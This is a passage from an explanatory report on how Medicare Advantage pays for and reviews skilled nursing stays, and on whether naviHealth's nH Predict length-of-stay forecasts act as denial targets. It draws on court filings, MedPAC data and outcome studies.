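# Predictions turned into targets in algorithmic utilization management

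## How Medicare Advantage pays for recovery after hospital

Older Americans who leave hospital after a fall, a stroke or an operation often spend days or weeks in a nursing facility, where nurses and therapists help them recover. Private insurers pay for many of these stays, and some use computer models to estimate how long each will last. With an estimate, a family knows roughly when to expect a relative home, and someone can order a walker in time. But the insurer also decides how long to keep paying, so its estimate of how long a patient will stay could become the length of stay it allows.

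Much of the public dispute over how Medicare Advantage covers recovery after hospital concerns nH Predict, a forecasting tool used by naviHealth, which a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. Patients and the estates of patients have sued, alleging that the company used the tool in place of physicians to deny coverage. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and describes nH Predict as an aid to planning care. To judge either account, a reader needs to know how the government pays the insurer, what the insurer must cover, and who decides when a stay ends.

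### A fixed payment for each member

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and older. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing facilities for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover their members' care under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Freed, Biniek and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare Advantage in 2026*, count 35 million members, or 55 percent of the people eligible to join. UnitedHealth Group's plans cover 9.3 million of those members.

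For each member, Medicare pays the plan a base rate multiplied by a risk score, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on Medicare. The base rate depends on the plan's bid, which is its estimate of what an average member's care will cost, and on a legal maximum called the benchmark. The risk score raises the payment for members who are likely to need expensive care and lowers it for the rest. For example, a hypothetical base rate of $14,000 and a risk score of 1.2 would give a payment of $16,800 for the year. The actual average payment per member in 2026 is $16,242.

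Medicare does not pay a plan more for the year when a member uses more care. If a member spends three weeks in a nursing facility, the plan bears the cost, and if the member goes home instead, the plan keeps the difference. MedPAC describes this as an incentive to cut unnecessary services and spend more on prevention, which is the reason for paying plans this way. The fixed payment also rewards a plan for cutting services that a patient needs, so the program relies on coverage rules and appeals to distinguish needed services from unnecessary ones.

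Some of a plan's savings go to its members rather than to profit. Nearly all plans bid below the benchmark, and Medicare then pays them the bid plus a rebate, typically 65 or 70 percent of the difference between the bid and the benchmark. Plans must use the rebate for extra benefits such as dental care or lower premiums, although by their own projections about 10 percent of it goes to administration and profit. A plan with lower costs can bid lower, offer more and attract more members, so competition also gives plans a reason to hold costs down.

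Recovery after hospital is an obvious place to look for savings. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the average cost of a stay in a skilled nursing facility at about $14,650 in 2022, against about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Those are traditional Medicare's costs, and private plans negotiate their own prices. At $14,650, one stay would use up about nine-tenths of the average payment a plan receives for a member in 2026.

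Members of private plans use skilled nursing facilities less than people in traditional Medicare. *MedPAC Data Shows Lower SNF Use Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries*, from the nursing facility trade association AHCA/NCAL, reports preliminary MedPAC figures for 2023 of 43 stays per 1,000 plan members and 53 per 1,000 people in traditional Medicare. The incentive would lead us to expect this gap. It could come from plans avoiding wasteful stays, from plans refusing needed ones, or from differences between the people who choose each kind of coverage. The totals alone cannot separate these causes.

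### What the plan has to cover

A skilled nursing facility provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation, including physical, occupational and speech therapy. Medicare Advantage plans must cover everything traditional Medicare covers and may add benefits, so the coverage test for a stay is the same under both.

The test appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Level of care requirement* (2017). The patient must need skilled nursing or skilled rehabilitation every day. "Skilled" means that a physician has ordered the service and that it takes a professional, such as a registered nurse or a physical therapist, to provide or supervise it. The services must also be ones that, "as a practical matter", only a skilled nursing facility can provide to an inpatient. And they must treat a condition that put the patient in hospital, or one that arose during the nursing stay itself. (Traditional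 Medicare also requires at least three days in hospital beforehand. Private plans may waive this.)

*PDPM Update SNF Level of Care Under PDPM Back to the Future*, in the trade magazine Provider, gives the working rule for "daily" care as nursing seven days a week or therapy at least five days a week.

The test addresses the duration of care only through a general requirement that the length and intensity of services be reasonable and necessary for the patient's condition, which calls for a judgment about the individual patient. It does not include an expected number of days. Coverage also does not depend on the patient recovering on schedule, or at all. The Social Security Administration (2022) gives the example of a patient dying of cancer who needs daily skilled care as an inpatient. Medicare covers the stay even though the patient may have only months to live.

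The test can shorten a stay as well as extend it. UnitedHealth Group's court filing points out that a person who needs skilled therapy but can get it effectively at home does not qualify for a facility. A patient who heals fast may therefore stop qualifying on day 9, while another with the same diagnosis may still qualify on day 40.

Medicare covers these stays for up to 100 days in each benefit period, its unit for counting an episode of illness. Coverage can stop earlier if the patient no longer needs skilled care, as Revenue Cycle Advisor explains. Under traditional Medicare, the patient pays nothing for the first 20 days and a daily charge from day 21 to day 100. CMS lists that charge as $217 in 2026 and $222 in 2027 in *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026). A patient who used all 100 days in 2026 would owe 80 times $217, or $17,360. Private plans can charge less.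 The daily charge gives some families a reason to want a short stay, but neither 20 nor 100 days is a standard length of stay, and neither is a measure of whether the patient still needs care.

### From the hospital bed to the last covered day

Utilization management is insurers' term for checking, before or during treatment, whether care is necessary and covered. Traditional Medicare does most of its checking after the patient has received the care. Private plans usually check earlier, and they check a nursing stay twice.

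While the patient is still in hospital, the hospital or the facility that would admit the patient next asks the plan to approve the admission. This is called prior authorization. At naviHealth the request goes to a care coordinator, a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist. According to UnitedHealth Group, a coordinator may approve a request but may not deny one. If the coordinator cannot establish that the stay is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a physician, who alone can refuse it. Federal rules are slightly more permissive. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, a physician "or other appropriate health care professional" with relevant expertise must review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

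This step can take time, which the patient spends in hospital. MedPAC (2026) preliminarily estimated that plan members who go on to a skilled nursing facility stay in hospital 19.6 percent longer than comparable patients in traditional Medicare, while the difference is 4.9 percent for patients who go home and look after themselves. Hospitals told MedPAC that they have more trouble discharging plan members to post-hospital care, and plans replied that their controls can be clinically appropriate. The larger difference for nursing facility patients looks like the effect of waiting for approval, but the estimate does not isolate the cause.

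If the plan refuses, the patient can pay privately, go without, or appeal. An appeal against a refused admission goes first to the plan and then, if the plan upholds its decision, to an independent reviewer. Further appeals go to a Medicare hearings office, then an appeals council, and finally a federal judge.

If the plan approves, the patient moves to the facility and continued-stay review begins. A coordinator sets a date for the review and gathers the facility's records on that date. The company says nH Predict is used in part to set the date. The coordinator then either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director. UnitedHealth Group says it has about 1,500 coordinators on continued-stay review, another 460 on prior authorization, and about 122 medical directors.

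Under that division of labor, only physicians can deny a stay, and they normally review only stays that a coordinator has not approved. So it seems that anything that sways coordinators, whether a rule, a habit or a manager's expectation, can affect how many stays come up for denial, even if every physician applies the coverage test faithfully. This is an inference from the procedure, not a finding about how naviHealth's staff behave.

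When the plan decides to end coverage, the facility must give the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days before coverage stops. The notice lists the last covered date, the date the patient becomes liable for the cost, and the right to a fast appeal. Acentra Health, one of the outside organizations that hear appeals, tells facilities that the plan, not the reviewer, determines when skilled care ends.

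The fast appeal goes straight to an outside reviewer, a Quality Improvement Organization under contract to Medicare. The deadline is noon on the day before care is due to end, according to Medicare Interactive, a consumer guide. Only patients who appeal receive a detailed explanation of why the plan is stopping payment. CMS states on the notice form that the reviewer will generally decide a plan member's case by the date coverage ends.

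If the notice arrives on Monday afternoon and coverage ends on Wednesday, the patient or a relative has until noon on Tuesday to appeal and should get an answer by about Wednesday. Coverage stops on the stated date unless the reviewer overturns the plan's decision, so a patient who stays on and loses must pay for the extra days. Until 2025, a member who missed the deadline could ask only the plan for a quick review of its decision, and one who left the facility on or before the last covered date lost the right to a fast appeal. *New NOMNC and DENC Notices Effective January 1* describes a change that has let members in both positions go to the outside reviewer since January 1, 2025.

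### Forecast, target and criterion

The same number of days can mean quite different things in this process, as in the case of an 80-year-old woman recovering from a broken hip.

A *forecast* is a model's estimate of how many days a patient will stay, based on what happened to similar patients. For this woman, the forecast is 17 days. A *target* is a number of days that staff are expected to achieve, with consequences for missing it. Her coordinator's manager wants her out by day 17 and marks the coordinator down if she stays longer. A *coverage criterion* is a condition that determines whether the plan must pay. Here, the criterion is that she needs daily skilled therapy and can in practice get it only in a facility.

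Suppose she still needs the therapy on day 18. The forecast was one day short, which is a small error and nobody's fault. The coordinator has missed the target and may have to answer for it. The woman still meets the criterion, so the plan should keep paying. The model's 17 changes from a forecast to a target when people start using it as one, even if the model stays the same.

A forecast built from similar patients also describes a group whose members differ. Suppose ten earlier patients with the same age, injury and general health stayed 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 22, 25 and 30 days. Their average stay is 17 days, which is a good forecast for the next such patient, but only one of the ten stayed exactly 17 days and four stayed longer. A model with more information could sort patients into narrower groups and reduce the spread. Some spread would remain because recovery also depends on things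 that happen after the model makes its forecast, such as an infection or a spouse turning out to be unable to help at home.

Medicare itself relies on group predictions when it pays the plans. MedPAC says risk adjustment is generally meant to predict costs accurately on average for large groups. An average works well enough for this because a plan that loses money on one member can make it up on another. Patients can't offset errors this way, since someone who needs 30 days of care gains nothing when another patient goes home after 8.

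## Earlier length-of-stay standards and the case for shorter stays

Medicare used group averages to pay hospitals long before insurers had tools like nH Predict. Until 1983 it mostly reimbursed hospitals for their costs, so a longer stay brought in more money. Congress then replaced reimbursement with a fixed payment for each case. The hospital assigns each patient to a diagnosis-related group of patients with similar diagnoses and treatments, and Medicare pays an amount based on the average cost of treating that group. If the amount for a routine hip replacement were $12,000, the hospital would get that much whether the patient went home on day 2 or day 5. Medicare pays more for unusually expensive cases.

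The average sets a fixed price here, as it does in Medicare's payments to plans, and gains on fast recoveries can offset losses on slow ones. Because the price is fixed, hospitals also gain from discharging patients once they can recover elsewhere, which for many older patients means in a nursing facility.

### Goal lengths of stay

Private insurers began using expected stays to review individual patients. In the 1990s many used guidelines from Milliman & Robertson, a Seattle consulting firm, which gave a "goal length of stay" for each condition. Health plans applied the guidelines widely, according to *Pediatric length of stay guidelines and routine practice* (2001). The firm explained in Relias Media's *Milliman & Robertson enhances products* that the goal was the stay possible for a patient who recovers optimally and without complications. It told users not to confuse the goal with an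 average or apply it to every patient.

The firm's clinicians drew on published research and on what some hospitals were already doing. They cited a program at Johns Hopkins as a national model for mastectomy without an overnight stay. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Myth and management in American hospitals* reports that each goal also assumed the hospital had taken certain steps. A heart attack patient might be ready to leave after three days, but only after starting beta-blockers, going through cardiac rehabilitation and seeing a dietitian. In a letter to the journal *Pediatrics*, *The Milliman-Robertson Length of Stay Debate*, Sparks (2000) compared the goals for children to par in golf, which most players never reach.

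By the firm's own figures, 40 to 80 percent of patients in several states met the goals, so 20 to 60 percent did not. A missed goal gave a reviewer good reason to ask what was delaying discharge, but it was weak evidence that the patient no longer needed hospital care.

Doctors complained that insurers treated the guidelines as strong evidence. The magazine Medical Economics gave the example of a heart failure patient who, under the guidelines, would in the best case go home the same day or the next. Most doctors would keep him four or five days longer, and might then get a call from the health plan asking why he was still there. The guideline for childbirth allowed 24 hours in hospital after a normal delivery. Protests against it helped persuade Congress in 1996 to require insurers to cover at least two days.

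The complaints continued after the 1990s. Around 2010 ASMBS, a professional society for weight-loss surgeons, gave its members a template letter for contesting denials of stays beyond 24 hours after gastric bypass. A fifth of its members had experienced more than five denials. These accounts are decent evidence that reviewers used the goals to end coverage, but they come mostly from doctors and the trade press and are a poor guide to how often it happened.

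Critics also disputed the numbers themselves. The research company HCIA-Sachs compared the goals for children with more than 3.5 million hospital cases from 1998. California Healthline's *HMO SUITS* reports that the goal for bacterial meningitis was 3 days, while the average stay was 8.5. Even at the 100 hospitals HCIA-Sachs rated highest, the average stay was shorter than the goal for only one of 36 conditions, according to Relias Media's *Even the best can't compete with M&R*. The comparison is a little unfair, since an average includes the complicated cases that the goal leaves out. But a plan that paid only up to the goal would have been asking for stays that leading hospitals did not typically achieve.

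Two Texas pediatricians, Thomas Cleary and William Riley, sued the firm over the guidelines. They claimed that it had falsely linked them to the work, as California Healthline's *CARE GUIDELINES* reported, and that the guidelines had "no basis in sound medical practice". They also alleged that the firm had offered a university pediatrics department $100,000 for its endorsement, according to Relias Media's *Milliman & Robertson guidelines under fire again*.

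The firm chose its goal lengths of stay to be ambitious, while a forecast is only meant to be accurate. A plan that held staff to a forecast would usually demand less of them than one that held them to a best-case goal. Under either standard, some patients would need to stay longer for reasons unrelated to waste.

### The case for managing nursing stays

Traditional Medicare pays nursing facilities for each day, which gives them the opposite incentive from hospitals. They have little reason to discharge patients or stop treatment, Rachel Werner, a health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Skilled Nursing News in *Facilities Grab Increased Share of Hospital Discharges* (2018). A facility loses income when a patient leaves and the bed stays empty, and the patient pays nothing to stay for the first 20 days. MedPAC's *Estimated association between Medicare Advantage enrollment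 and hospitals' and post-acute care providers' finances* (2026) describes persistently high profit margins on traditional Medicare patients, which reward facilities for providing more care.

The best-known evidence of waste is the regional variation in Medicare spending. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health policy, reported that this variation would fall by 73 percent if regions did not differ in post-acute care, the care patients receive after leaving hospital. Post-acute care makes up only about 15 percent of Medicare spending, according to *How Medicare can reduce waste in post-acute care*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Regions therefore differ much more in their spending on post-acute care than on most other care. The brief reports no evidence of better recovery in the expensive regions that might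 justify the extra spending.

Doctors also have little research on how much of this care a patient needs. Where clinical guidance is limited, payment rules and local habit have more influence on how long people stay.

Some studies suggest that many patients could leave sooner. According to the trade publication McKnight's, Brian McGarry of the University of Rochester and his colleagues found that leaving a nursing facility a week sooner made no difference to rehospitalization by day 28 for 98 percent of the patients who left early. One of the researchers estimated that about 10 percent of patients in these facilities could go home a week earlier and "would be fine". A longer stay also delays the return home that many patients want, and after day 20 it can cost them money.

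Health plans can steer patients to better facilities, follow their progress and arrange help at home, which traditional Medicare mostly can't do. In her Senate testimony, *Examining Health Care Denials and Delays in Medicare Advantage*, Grabert (2023) argues that plans use prior authorization to fill gaps left by Medicare's own payment rules. Her main example is inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, which provide more intensive therapy than nursing facilities. She also cites a 2022 Congressional Budget Office estimate that a bill adding requirements to plans' prior authorization would cost $16.2 billion over ten years, because members would use more services and plans would raise their bids. The estimate doesn't separate needed services from unneeded ones.

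### Outcomes in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare

Most of the large studies have found that plans' members have shorter stays and do about as well afterwards, which is roughly what would happen if plans were mainly cutting waste.

Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2017), in *Less Intense Postacute Care, Better Outcomes For Enrollees In Medicare Advantage*, examined about 2.2 million episodes of care beginning with a hospital stay for joint replacement, stroke or heart failure between January 2011 and June 2013. They compared Medicare Advantage members with traditional Medicare patients from the same hospital, adjusted for age, income, diagnosis and other illnesses, and followed everyone for 90 days. Comparing patients within the same hospital removes differences between hospitals, but the study couldn't adjust for patient differences that hospital records don't capture, such as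 how well someone could walk or whether family lived nearby.

In the largest recent study, *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025), Roy, Hutchins and colleagues tried harder to account for the fact that people choose their coverage. They started with 7.3 million hospital patients from 2015 and 2021. Medicare Advantage grew quickly between those years, so they matched plan members from 2021 with similar people who had traditional Medicare in 2015. They also matched traditional Medicare patients across the same two years, then measured how much more the first group had changed than the second.

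Average nursing stays fell from 39.6 days to 21.5 in the plan group and from 35.5 to 26.2 in the traditional group. After adjustment, stays fell 6.3 days more in the plan group than in the traditional group. The table gives the main adjusted results of both studies, with the difference for Medicare Advantage in each column.

| Study and patients | Nursing facility stay | Readmission to hospital | Return home | Deaths |
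|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huckfeldt and colleagues, joint replacement | 3.2 days shorter | 0.8 points lower | 0.8 points more living in the community at day 90 | No significant difference |
| Same study, stroke | 3.5 days shorter | 1.9 points lower | 2.9 points more | No significant difference |
| Same study, heart failure | 1.7 days shorter | 3.2 points lower | 1.7 points more | No significant difference |
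| Roy and colleagues, all conditions | 6.3 days shorter | 1.5 points lower | 1.9 more days in the community out of 100 | 0.3 points lower |

Hip fracture patients show a similar pattern. *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes* (Kumar, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) found that plan members stayed 5.1 fewer days than traditional Medicare patients in the same facilities and received about 12 fewer minutes of therapy a day. Plan members were also readmitted less often and returned home successfully more often.

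Selection remains the main concern. In *Community Discharge After Skilled Nursing Facilities Between Medicare Fee-for-Service and Medicare Advantage*, Rivera-Hernandez, Chou and Kumar (2024) found that, among 2.4 million nursing facility admissions in 2020, 53.6 percent of plan members returned successfully to the community, against 42.7 percent of traditional Medicare patients. That 11-point gap is far larger than the 1 to 3 points that Huckfeldt and colleagues found after adjustment, so much of it probably reflects who joins the plans. The matching by Roy and colleagues was also imperfect. In their plan group, 44 percent of the 2015 patients also had Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes, compared with 21 percent of the 2021 patients. They adjusted for this, but the adjustment may not fully correct for such a large difference.

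Ohio moved most of its retired state employees from Medicare Advantage in 2015 to traditional Medicare in 2016. Because most of these patients did not choose to switch, the change allows a cleaner comparison. Becker's reported in *Medicare Advantage enrollees receive less postacute care* that they received more intensive care after leaving the hospital once they had switched, with no significant change in short-term outcomes. This supports the argument that the extra care was wasteful, although harms that are small or slow to appear may not show up in a study.

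Readmission, return home and death also leave out much of what rehabilitation is for. Roy and colleagues measured daily activities such as dressing and bathing, and found that plan members in nursing facilities were 2.7 percentage points more likely to improve, with a similar advantage in home health care. However, Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes*, found that among 285,000 home health patients, plan members were less likely to improve in mobility and self-care, although they had shorter care and were more likely to be discharged to the community. A patient living at home may still be unable to get out of the bath, and none of these studies measured how much work fell to the family.

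We also can't credit the good results to shorter stays alone. Huckfeldt and colleagues found that the average hospital sent its plan members to 16 nursing facilities and its traditional Medicare patients to 30, partly because it had fewer plan members. If plans chose better facilities, their members might have done well despite leaving early. Plan members may also have spent some of the saved days in the hospital, where those bound for a nursing facility now wait longer. Traditional Medicare patients admitted to nursing facilities between 2012 and 2016 had spent an average of 6.3 days in the hospital. MedPAC's estimate of a 19.6 percent longer hospital stay would add about 1.2 days, a modest part of the saving in nursing days.

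MedPAC warns against assuming that lower use reflects either inappropriate cuts or greater efficiency.

### What is known about naviHealth's effect

These comparisons cover Medicare Advantage as a whole. Roy and colleagues had no details of members' plans, so they couldn't distinguish plans that used naviHealth from those that didn't.

In marketing material, naviHealth put the average nursing stay in traditional Medicare at 28 days and said its clients often cut stays by 20 percent, and in some cases by up to 40 percent. A 20 percent cut would reduce 28 days to about 22. But stays were falling anyway, and the average for the traditional Medicare group in Roy and colleagues' data dropped by 26 percent between 2015 and 2021. A client comparing its stays before and after hiring naviHealth could therefore have seen a large drop that the company did little to cause.

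Independent before-and-after evidence is scarce. *Evaluation of the Skilled Nursing Facility (SNF) Transitional Care Management Program* (2019) describes a five-hospital health system that bought access to LiveSafe, a naviHealth tool that helps staff decide what level of care a patient needs. The system piloted its program at one hospital in 2015 and extended it to all five in 2017. The program also assigned a care manager to follow each patient through the nursing facility stay, so comparing stays before and after would measure the combined effect of the tool and the care managers. The patients had traditional Medicare, under an arrangement that makes hospitals and doctors accountable for the cost of care, so nobody was using the tool to decide Medicare Advantage coverage.

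### Patients who need the longest stays

Some research does find harm from shorter stays. Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of Medicare copayments for skilled nursing facilities*, studied 291,134 stays in traditional Medicare by patients who had already used some of their covered days. The copayment starts on day 21, so a patient who had used 12 days would reach it after 8 more, and one who had used 5 would reach it after 15. Because the copayment leads some patients to go home early for financial rather than medical reasons, the researchers could estimate the effect of a shorter stay without simply comparing sicker patients with healthier ones.

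The researchers found that each day cut from a stay raised the chance of readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital by 1.5 percentage points. Medicare saved $396 per patient over 90 days. One weakness of the method is that patients who have used more days may already be sicker. The researchers adjusted for this, and the result held when they analyzed patients with more and fewer illnesses separately.

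If the same effect applied to everyone, the 6.3 days in the study by Roy and colleagues would have raised readmissions by more than 9 points, but readmissions fell by 1.5 points. The two studies looked at very different patients. Patients in the copayment study were on a repeat stay, and 29 percent of them returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 14 percent of nursing facility patients generally. Roy and colleagues left out anyone who had been in a hospital or nursing facility in the previous 100 days, which would exclude essentially all patients in the copayment study. They warn that their findings may not apply to people with high needs.

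*The Value of an Additional Day of Post-acute Care* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2023) examines which patients benefit from longer stays. It uses the fact that stays in traditional Medicare are shorter in counties where more people have private plans. On average, an extra day lowered readmissions only slightly, and the savings did not cover the cost of the day. The most complex patients, who had the longest predicted stays, benefited most. This is good evidence that many days are poor value and that cutting days evenly would hurt some patients more than others.

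The average outcome can improve even when some patients suffer this kind of harm. Suppose a plan has 1,000 members in nursing facilities, 900 with routine needs and 100 with complex ones. The routine patients used to stay 20 days, and 20 percent of them returned to hospital. The plan shortens their stays to 15 days and sends them to better facilities, and the share who return falls to 18 percent. The complex patients used to stay 50 days, and 30 percent returned. The plan cuts their stays to 35 days, and the share who return rises to 40 percent. Across all 1,000 members, the share still falls, from 21 percent to 20.2 percent.

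The average stay falls from 23 days to 17. Readmissions fall from 210 to 202, because 18 fewer routine patients and 10 more complex patients go back to hospital. A study that reported only the overall figures would show shorter stays and slightly better outcomes, much as the real studies did, but would not show that one complex patient in ten was readmitted because of the change.

These numbers are invented, and the same averages could arise with no harm to anyone. But real stays are skewed enough that the problem could occur. Among the hip fracture patients with traditional Medicare, half left within 31 days, but the average was 44.7 days because some stayed far longer. A fall of 5.1 days in an average like this could mean that everyone left 5.1 days sooner, or that one patient in ten left 51 days sooner. In that study, the median was also six days lower for plan members, so the difference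 did not come only from the longest stays.

To find out whether saving money through shorter stays harms complex patients, researchers would need to report outcomes separately for the patients with the longest expected stays.

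## What the nH Predict model was trained to forecast

Identifying the patients with the longest expected stays requires estimating each patient's length of stay soon after arrival. nH Predict produces such an estimate. Its meaning depends on whose stays naviHealth used to build the model and why those stays ended when they did.

### From SeniorMetrix to UnitedHealth

naviHealth grew out of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, which encouraged Medicare to pay providers a lump sum in advance and let them gain from using fewer services. Tom Scully, who had run CMS under George W. Bush, saw a business in this. Ross and Herman (2023), who investigated naviHealth for the health news outlet STAT, report that Scully found a small data company called SeniorMetrix, bought it for $6 million and renamed it naviHealth. "They had an algorithm," he recalled on a podcast in 2020.

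So some version of the algorithm is older than naviHealth. But the patients suing UnitedHealth allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2024) that naviHealth developed nH Predict in response to the 2010 law. Both accounts could be right if naviHealth rebuilt the algorithm it had bought, but the public record doesn't show how much of the original remains.

naviHealth offered to manage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and to share any savings with the insurer. By the summer of 2015 it was doing this for more than 2 million people. Scully sold the company that year to Cardinal Health for $410 million, and a private equity firm paid $1.3 billion for it in 2018. In July 2019 naviHealth began reviewing nursing stays for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business. Optum, the group's health services division, bought naviHealth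 in May 2020. The price was $2.5 billion, which the company admits in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

When nH Predict was first used for UnitedHealthcare's members, naviHealth couldn't yet have trained it on stays that it had managed for UnitedHealthcare. It could have trained the model on stays that it had managed for other insurers, and its work might already have shortened those stays.

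### What goes in and what comes out

According to Ross and Herman, the inputs include the patient's main diagnosis, other medical problems, age, living situation and physical function. The tool compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and produces a six-page report. Former employees said staff ran the tool while the patient was still in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility.

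When the algorithm is run affects its forecast, because a patient's function can change within days. Gloria Bent, whose husband Gary was recovering from brain surgery, said naviHealth gave her a discharge date before the facility's staff had evaluated him. naviHealth later dropped the date. The company said its policy is to run the algorithm after the staff's evaluation. If someone ran it earlier in Gary's case, the forecast would have relied on how he was doing in the hospital.

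UnitedHealth Group lists six outputs in its February 2026 court filing:

- the function a patient may regain in the facility
- the help the patient will need from a caregiver after discharge
- the risk of a return to hospital
- the estimated length of stay
- the intensity of therapy
- the settings to which similar members went on discharge

A family or a discharge planner could use every item on this list, but none of the items estimates whether the patient will still meet Medicare's coverage test on a given day.

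The company also says that the model's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities, and that naviHealth doesn't use the model for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals. In May 2023, naviHealth's coordinators stopped using it in prior authorization, so a forecast could still affect coverage only in continued-stay review.

### What naviHealth has not disclosed

The figure of 6 million patients is often repeated, but the complaint takes it from STAT, so the two are not independent sources. In *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Christine Huberty (2023), a Wisconsin lawyer who represents patients in coverage appeals, cites a naviHealth video for a vaguer claim of "millions of past beneficiary data points". She also attached an nH Predict output sheet dated June 7, 2019. UnitedHealth Group denies the complaint's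 whole paragraph about the database and inputs. That paragraph also alleges that the model recommends denials, so the company's answer leaves unclear whether it disputes the 6 million.

A naviHealth manager told Ross and Herman that the company had built the database over many years from providers' reports on the care patients received and how they fared. naviHealth had not disclosed exactly where the data came from, which kinds of patients it covered, or their breakdown by age, race and income.

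The forecasting method is also unknown. "Finding similar patients" could mean that the software averages the stays of a few hundred close matches. It could equally be a loose description of a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a stay. The two methods can give different forecasts for a patient with few close matches.

NaviHealth has also not published a study comparing its forecasts with actual stays. The complaint cites a 90 percent error rate, but this figure is based on the alleged share of denials that are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation. Even if the share is right, it describes disputed coverage decisions and doesn't measure how many days the forecasts were off.

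It is also unclear whether naviHealth retrained the model after 2019. Retraining would matter a great deal if earlier forecasts had helped determine when the newer stays ended.

The lawsuit may not settle these questions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court did not order the company to provide the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the tool, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to a claim for breach of contract. The plaintiffs' experts could probably learn from the documents what the model was for, but without the data they could not rerun it to measure its error.

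### Why length of stay is a poor label for need

Developers train a forecasting model on records of past cases. Each record contains a description of the patient, such as age and diagnosis, and a *label*, the known outcome that the model should reproduce. Training adjusts the model until its estimates are as close as possible to the labels. Based on public descriptions of nH Predict, the label for its length-of-stay forecast appears to be the number of days each patient spent in the facility.

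Suppose the developers measured the forecast's closeness to the recorded stay, *Y*, by squared error, a common choice. The best possible forecast for patients with description *x* is then their average recorded stay, E[*Y* | *x*]. More data and a better algorithm bring the forecast closer to that average, but not to the number of days these patients needed, *N*, unless *Y* and *N* happen to agree.

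They often won't agree, because people leave nursing facilities for many reasons besides recovery. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT. As quoted in Futurism's *America's Largest Health Insurer Denying Care With AI That's Wrong 90 Percent* (2023), he pointed to people who leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. He argued that a model trained on their stays picks up the health system's inequalities.

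Three hypothetical patients with the same description each need 24 days of care. One stays for all 24. Another goes home on day 20 to avoid the daily charge that starts on day 21. The third loses coverage on day 14 and leaves that day because they can't afford to stay. Their average stay is 19.3 days, so a well-trained model would forecast about 19 days for the next such patient, although all three needed 24.

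Discharge dates follow payment rules. Chatterjee and colleagues (2019) found that many more traditional Medicare patients left nursing facilities on day 20 than on day 19 or day 21, and that those leaving on day 20 came disproportionately from poorer and minority groups. Payment can also lengthen stays. Long-term care hospitals treat very sick patients for weeks, and Medicare has paid them much more once a patient's stay passes a set day. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018) found that discharges from these hospitals jumped just after that day. nH Predict doesn't use data from long-term care hospitals, but ordinary nursing facilities also earn more from longer stays when Medicare pays them by the day.

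An insurer could therefore reply to Obermeyer that past stays were, if anything, too long. Suppose the example had a fourth patient, who also needed 24 days but stayed 34 because the facility had no reason to send her home. The average would rise to 23 days, close to the 24 that everyone needed, but only because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without knowing which patients are in naviHealth's database, we can't tell whether its forecasts are too short or too long overall. They could be too short for some groups and too long for others.

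If the records show why each stay ended, a developer can partly correct for this problem by treating a patient who lost coverage on day 14 as someone who needed *at least* 14 days. Statisticians call such an observation censored and have standard methods for it, but these work poorly when the patients who leave early differ from the rest in ways that aren't recorded. Nothing public shows whether naviHealth made this correction.

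Obermeyer had already found a similar problem in a model that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Its developers had trained it to predict cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that less money went to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, so the model understated how much help Black patients needed, even if it predicted cost well. In his comment on nH Predict, he applies the same reasoning to a different label. The argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement, and outsiders can't check how large the effect is without naviHealth's data.

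### Four different numbers of days

People arguing about nH Predict often confuse four quantities that are all measured in days. The 80-year-old woman with a broken hip, whose forecast was 17 days, can have a different number for each. The figures are invented.

| Quantity | What determines it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| How long similar patients stayed | Their recovery, money, families, facilities and insurers | 17 |
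| How long she needs to be in a facility | How she heals and what help she has at home | 30 |
| How long Medicare's test would cover her | Whether she needs daily skilled care that only a facility can practically provide | 24 |
| How long the insurer would pay if it considered only cost | The price of another day against the cost of what may happen if she leaves | 14 |

She needs therapy five days a week until day 24. After that, two sessions a week are enough, and she no longer meets Medicare's test for covering the stay. But she still can't get to the toilet alone, her husband can't lift her, and a home aide doesn't start until day 30. Medicare calls help with things like washing, dressing and using the toilet custodial care, and generally doesn't cover a stay when that is all the patient needs. A plan could therefore stop paying on day 24 without breaking the rules, even though she wasn't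 ready to go home, but it couldn't stop on day 17.

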